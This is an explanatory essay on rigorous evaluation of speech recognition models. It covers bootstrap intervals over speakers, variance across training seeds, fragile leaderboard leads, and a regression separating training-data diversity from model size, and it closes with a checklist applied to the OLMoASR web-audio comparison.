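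One simulation used 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30, with a true difference of 0.5 points between two systems. When errors within a block were strongly correlated, the 95% intervals from resampling individual recordings contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 96%. The two simulated systems made errors independently of each other, which removes the benefit of pairing, so real comparisons may be less affected. Even so, on the AMI meetings, resampling blocks widened the interval around a real improvement of 1.80 points from 1.67–1.94 to 1.51–2.09.

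Comparisons between groups of speakers, such as two accents, can't use pairing, and the risk of a false result is higher. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, compared men and women on LibriSpeech. When they sampled recordings individually, men had a significantly lower WER on test-clean (40 speakers) and a significantly higher one on test-other (33 speakers). Neither result was significant once they accounted for differences between speakers.

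For test sets without speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) proposes a way to estimate which recordings belong together. For testers who make new recordings, labelling the speakers and recording many people for a short time each is easier.

### Luck in training

The bootstrap treats the trained models as fixed, so it doesn't measure whether another training run on the same audio would have done as well. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) distinguishes evaluating a system, meaning one trained model, from evaluating a method. Claims about training on web audio concern a method, so testing them requires several training runs.

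The choice of seed can change WER far more on unfamiliar audio than on familiar audio. For *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with a built-in language model on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, using six seeds. The gap between the best and worst WER was 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and 8.57 points on Common Voice. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score. Testing a single run on LibriSpeech alone would not have revealed this variation.

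The spread across seeds also exceeded the uncertainty from the test recordings. On Black speakers in Fair-Speech, a test set labelled by ethnicity, WER varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found the reverse in its case studies, where data sampling caused the most variation, so an analysis should account for both sources.

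Ginjala and colleagues started every run from the same partly trained model, so the seeds changed little more than the order of the data and which connections the training switched off at random. They expect results to vary more when training from scratch, which also randomises the starting parameters. The seed had less effect on the gaps between groups of speakers when they trained on 960 hours that included harder recordings. Results may therefore vary more between seeds when models are trained on narrow audio than on diverse audio, so the tester should calculate the spread for each training set separately.

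If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, two single runs must differ by more than about 2.77σ before random variation in training becomes an unlikely explanation. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both runs vary. In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser for Garhwali, a Himalayan language, with five seeds and found that σ was 0.61 points, so two single runs of that system would have to differ by more than about 1.7 points.

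Batra and colleagues also tested a modified training loss, which gave a higher WER than the ordinary loss on all five seeds, by 0.81 points on average. Its best run had a WER of 46.77%, lower than the ordinary loss's average of 47.02%, so that run alone could have passed for an improvement.

A significance test on so few runs has a built-in limit. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired scores, and if one method wins on all n seeds its smallest possible two-sided p-value is

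p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The smallest two-sided p-value a paired permutation test can give is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.25 with three, so neither can reach the customary 0.05 however large the gain. The tester should instead report each run's score, the average difference and a confidence interval for that difference. *Good practices* prefers intervals because they give the range of differences compatible with the data.

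*Neyshekar* (2026), a study of Persian speech recognition, is a good model for reporting. It gives the standard deviation over three seeds separately from a paired bootstrap of 20,000 draws, and repeats the bootstrap by contributor for its own test set. It also acknowledges that the seed and contributor estimates are rough, since they rest on three seeds and 30 contributors.

Reporting only the best run is not a solution. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and found that a lower loss on held-out data did not guarantee a lower WER.

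### Which tests drive the average

A plain average over test sets can hide which sets produced a difference. Ngo and colleagues' smallest OLMoASR model has an average WER of 20.5% on 14 sets of short recordings, against 20.1% for Whisper tiny, but it has the lower WER on eight of the 14.

Whisper's lead comes from two sets, CHiME-6 (41.3% against OLMoASR's 45.2%) and the distant-microphone AMI meetings (50.3% against 55.4%). Without them, OLMoASR leads with an average of 15.6% against Whisper's 15.9%.

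Averaging the logarithms of the WERs gives a 10% reduction in errors the same weight on every test. By that measure, OLMoASR makes 1.3% fewer errors over all 14 sets. But this average gives the difference between 5.6% and 5.0% on read newspaper sentences more weight than the five-point difference on distant meetings, so the plain average is a better guide for someone who needs to transcribe meetings. The best choice is to print every test set's WER beside whichever average the tester chose in advance.

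*Position* (Oh, 2026) gives three quick checks for a fragile lead. A lead is fragile if the leader wins on 60% of the tests or fewer, if removing a fifth of the tests or fewer reverses the order, or if the average lead is no more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across tests. Whisper tiny's lead fails all three checks, since the model wins on 43% of the tests, removing two of the 14 tests reverses the order, and the average lead is 0.19 standard deviations.

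Oh applied these checks to the top 20 models on the Open ASR Leaderboard in October 2025. Of the 190 pairs, 46% failed at least one check, and only 9% differed significantly. The leaderboard's main English ranking uses only eight test sets, so a significance test has little power, and the models in the other 91% of pairs may still differ. But the order of the top models means little. In March 2026 the first three systems had average WERs of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, according to the updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

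### Separating diversity from size

The tester can now estimate how much diversity and size each contribute, and whether one changes the effect of the other:

log WER = a + b × diversity + c × size + d × (diversity × size)

In the simplest case, diversity is 0 for audiobooks and 1 for clear web audio, and size is 0 for small models and 1 for large ones. Then a is the log WER of a small model trained on audiobooks, b is the change from diverse audio, c is the change from greater size, and d is any further change from combining the two. With three model sizes, the tester can set size to the logarithm of the number of parameters instead.

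Logarithms turn percentage changes into sums. A value of b = −0.51 multiplies a small model's errors by e^(−0.51), or about 0.6, a cut of 40%. The figures below are invented to show how the statistical model works.

| Invented case | Small, narrow | Small, diverse | Large, narrow | Large, diverse | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 30% | 18% | −0.51 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 24% | 30% | 27% | −0.51 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
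| 3 | 40% | 24% | 20% | 18% | −0.51 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

In case 1, diversity cuts errors by 40% at both sizes, so d is zero. The gap in points still shrinks from 16 to 12, because the large models make fewer errors to begin with. A tester who looked only at points might conclude that model size had replaced a quarter of the benefit of diversity.

In case 2, diversity cuts the large models' errors by only 10%, and d is 0.41. Size seems to have replaced most of the benefit of diversity. But the large diverse model has a higher WER than the small diverse one (27% against 24%), so the tester should first check whether the large models trained long enough on the diverse audio. Case 3 has the same d without this problem. Size alone halves the errors, and diversity then adds little. The tester should therefore report the four WERs alongside d.

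For the real analysis, the regression that Liu and colleagues used to compare groups of speakers is a good starting point. It counts the errors in each recording:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + a + b × diversity + c × size + d × (diversity × size) + speaker + run

Moving log(words) to the left side of the equation gives the model for log WER. Modelling error counts also works for recordings that a model transcribes perfectly, where log WER is undefined. The speaker term accounts for people who are hard to recognise. The run term, added for this experiment, accounts for training runs that do well by chance because of their random seed. Without it, the analysis would treat thousands of recordings transcribed by one model as thousands of independent results about its training audio.

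The regression can also include properties of the test recordings, such as noise level. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups of speakers with equal underlying error rates, but gave 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's a property that raised errors by 11%. A plain comparison found a difference between the groups 83% of the time, while the regression that included the property found one 5% of the time, which is the expected false-positive rate.

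The interaction d is hard to measure because it depends on four averages. If log WER varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and each average comes from three runs, then

standard error of d = s × √(4/3)

If s were 0.05, meaning that runs typically differ by about 5% of their errors, the 95% interval around a d of zero would be ±0.13. If diversity cut the small models' errors by 40%, it could then cut the large models' errors by anything from 31% to 47%. With a spread of about 19%, like the one Ginjala and colleagues found on Common Voice, the range would be 2% to 63%, which is too wide to be useful. These ranges assume 12 runs. The full design estimates the same terms from 72 runs, so its intervals should be narrower, but the tester should never report "no interaction" without the interval.

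The same model can separate the effects of variety and noise if noise replaces size as a factor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the WER on new recordings in noisy places is 40% after training on clean audiobooks, 32% on noisy audiobooks, 28% on clear web audio and 22.4% on noisy web audio. Variety cuts errors by 30%, noise by 20%, and the two together by 44%, so d is zero and each cuts errors by the same proportion with or without the other. If noisy web audio had also given 28%, noise would not have helped once the speech was varied, and d would be 0.22. Part of d could come from the difference between added and natural noise. The extra training set of clear web speech with added noise can check this.

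### From patterns to versions of the claim

The table assumes equal hours and differences that are larger than both kinds of luck.

| Pattern in the results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Clear web audio beats clean audiobooks on most tests, including telephone calls, at every model size | The variety claim |
| Noisy sets beat clear sets on noisy tests, for audiobooks as well as web audio | The noise claim, with added noise as a cheap way to get the benefit |
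| Noisy web audio beats clear web audio in noisy places, but noisy audiobooks do no better than clean ones | The noise claim for natural noise only |
| Clear and noisy web audio score the same, and both beat the audiobooks | The variety claim, and evidence against the noise claim |
| Web audio helps with meetings and interviews, but not with telephone calls, which every training set lacked | Matching: web audio helps with the kinds of audio it contains |
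| Noisy audiobooks help only on clean recordings with added noise, and noisy web audio only in real noisy places | Matching again: each kind of noise prepares a model for itself |
| Small models gain from web audio and large ones hardly do | A benefit for small models, which greater size can replace |
| Web audio helps at 3,000 hours but not at 14,000 | A saving in hours, which more audiobooks could replace |
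| Errors fall by the same percentage on every test, including LibriSpeech test-clean | A better recogniser overall, with no special gain in robustness |
| The order changes between seeds, or when one test set is left out | No version of the claim |

If a model improves only on tests that resemble the training source, the gain is still useful to a developer who knows what audio to expect. But it gives no reason to expect good results on other kinds of audio.

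### A checklist for other people's papers

Few readers will run such an experiment, but the same questions help in judging a published one. The right-hand column applies them to Ngo and colleagues' claim that training on their web audio improves performance and robustness "over academic data at the same scale".

| Question | Web audio against academic corpora |
|---|---|
| Do the models differ only in their training audio? | Yes. Both have 244 million parameters and the same training recipe. |
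| Did they get the same distinct hours, as well as the same total? | Only the total. The academic model repeated its audio up to four times. |
| Are the clip lengths and transcripts comparable? | No. The web audio came as long recordings and the academic audio mostly as short clips, with transcripts from different sources. |
| Could either model have trained on audio like the tests? | Yes. Most of the short-form tests come from corpora in the academic mixture, which favours the academic model. |
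| Are there tests unlike both training sets? | The team names two, CHiME-6 and CORAAL. |
| Is there an interval for luck in the test recordings? | No. |
| Is there more than one training run per condition? | No. |
| Does the result hold on most tests, and without any one of them? | Readers can't check, because the paper plots only averages for this comparison. |
| Did the team test more than one model size? | Not in this comparison. |

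Which model each flaw favours matters as much as the number of flaws. The overlap with the tests favours the academic model, so it can't explain why the web model did better at 113,000 and 226,000 hours. Repeating the academic audio favours the web model, though probably not by much. The 0.2-point gap at 452,000 hours is too small to interpret from single runs, since Teke's three runs of one Turkish recogniser differed by 0.3 points.

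At one model size, training on a filtered web collection worked at least as well as training on the same amount of audio from a mixture of academic corpora, and better on two less familiar tests. The comparison gives no evidence that noise was the reason, and it can't separate the effect of variety from that of recording length. It also doesn't show whether a larger model would have needed the web audio less.

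Some of this would take little compute to fix. Repeating all six runs with two more seeds would process about 3.2 million hours of audio, roughly one and a half times as much as the team used to train its main model of that size.
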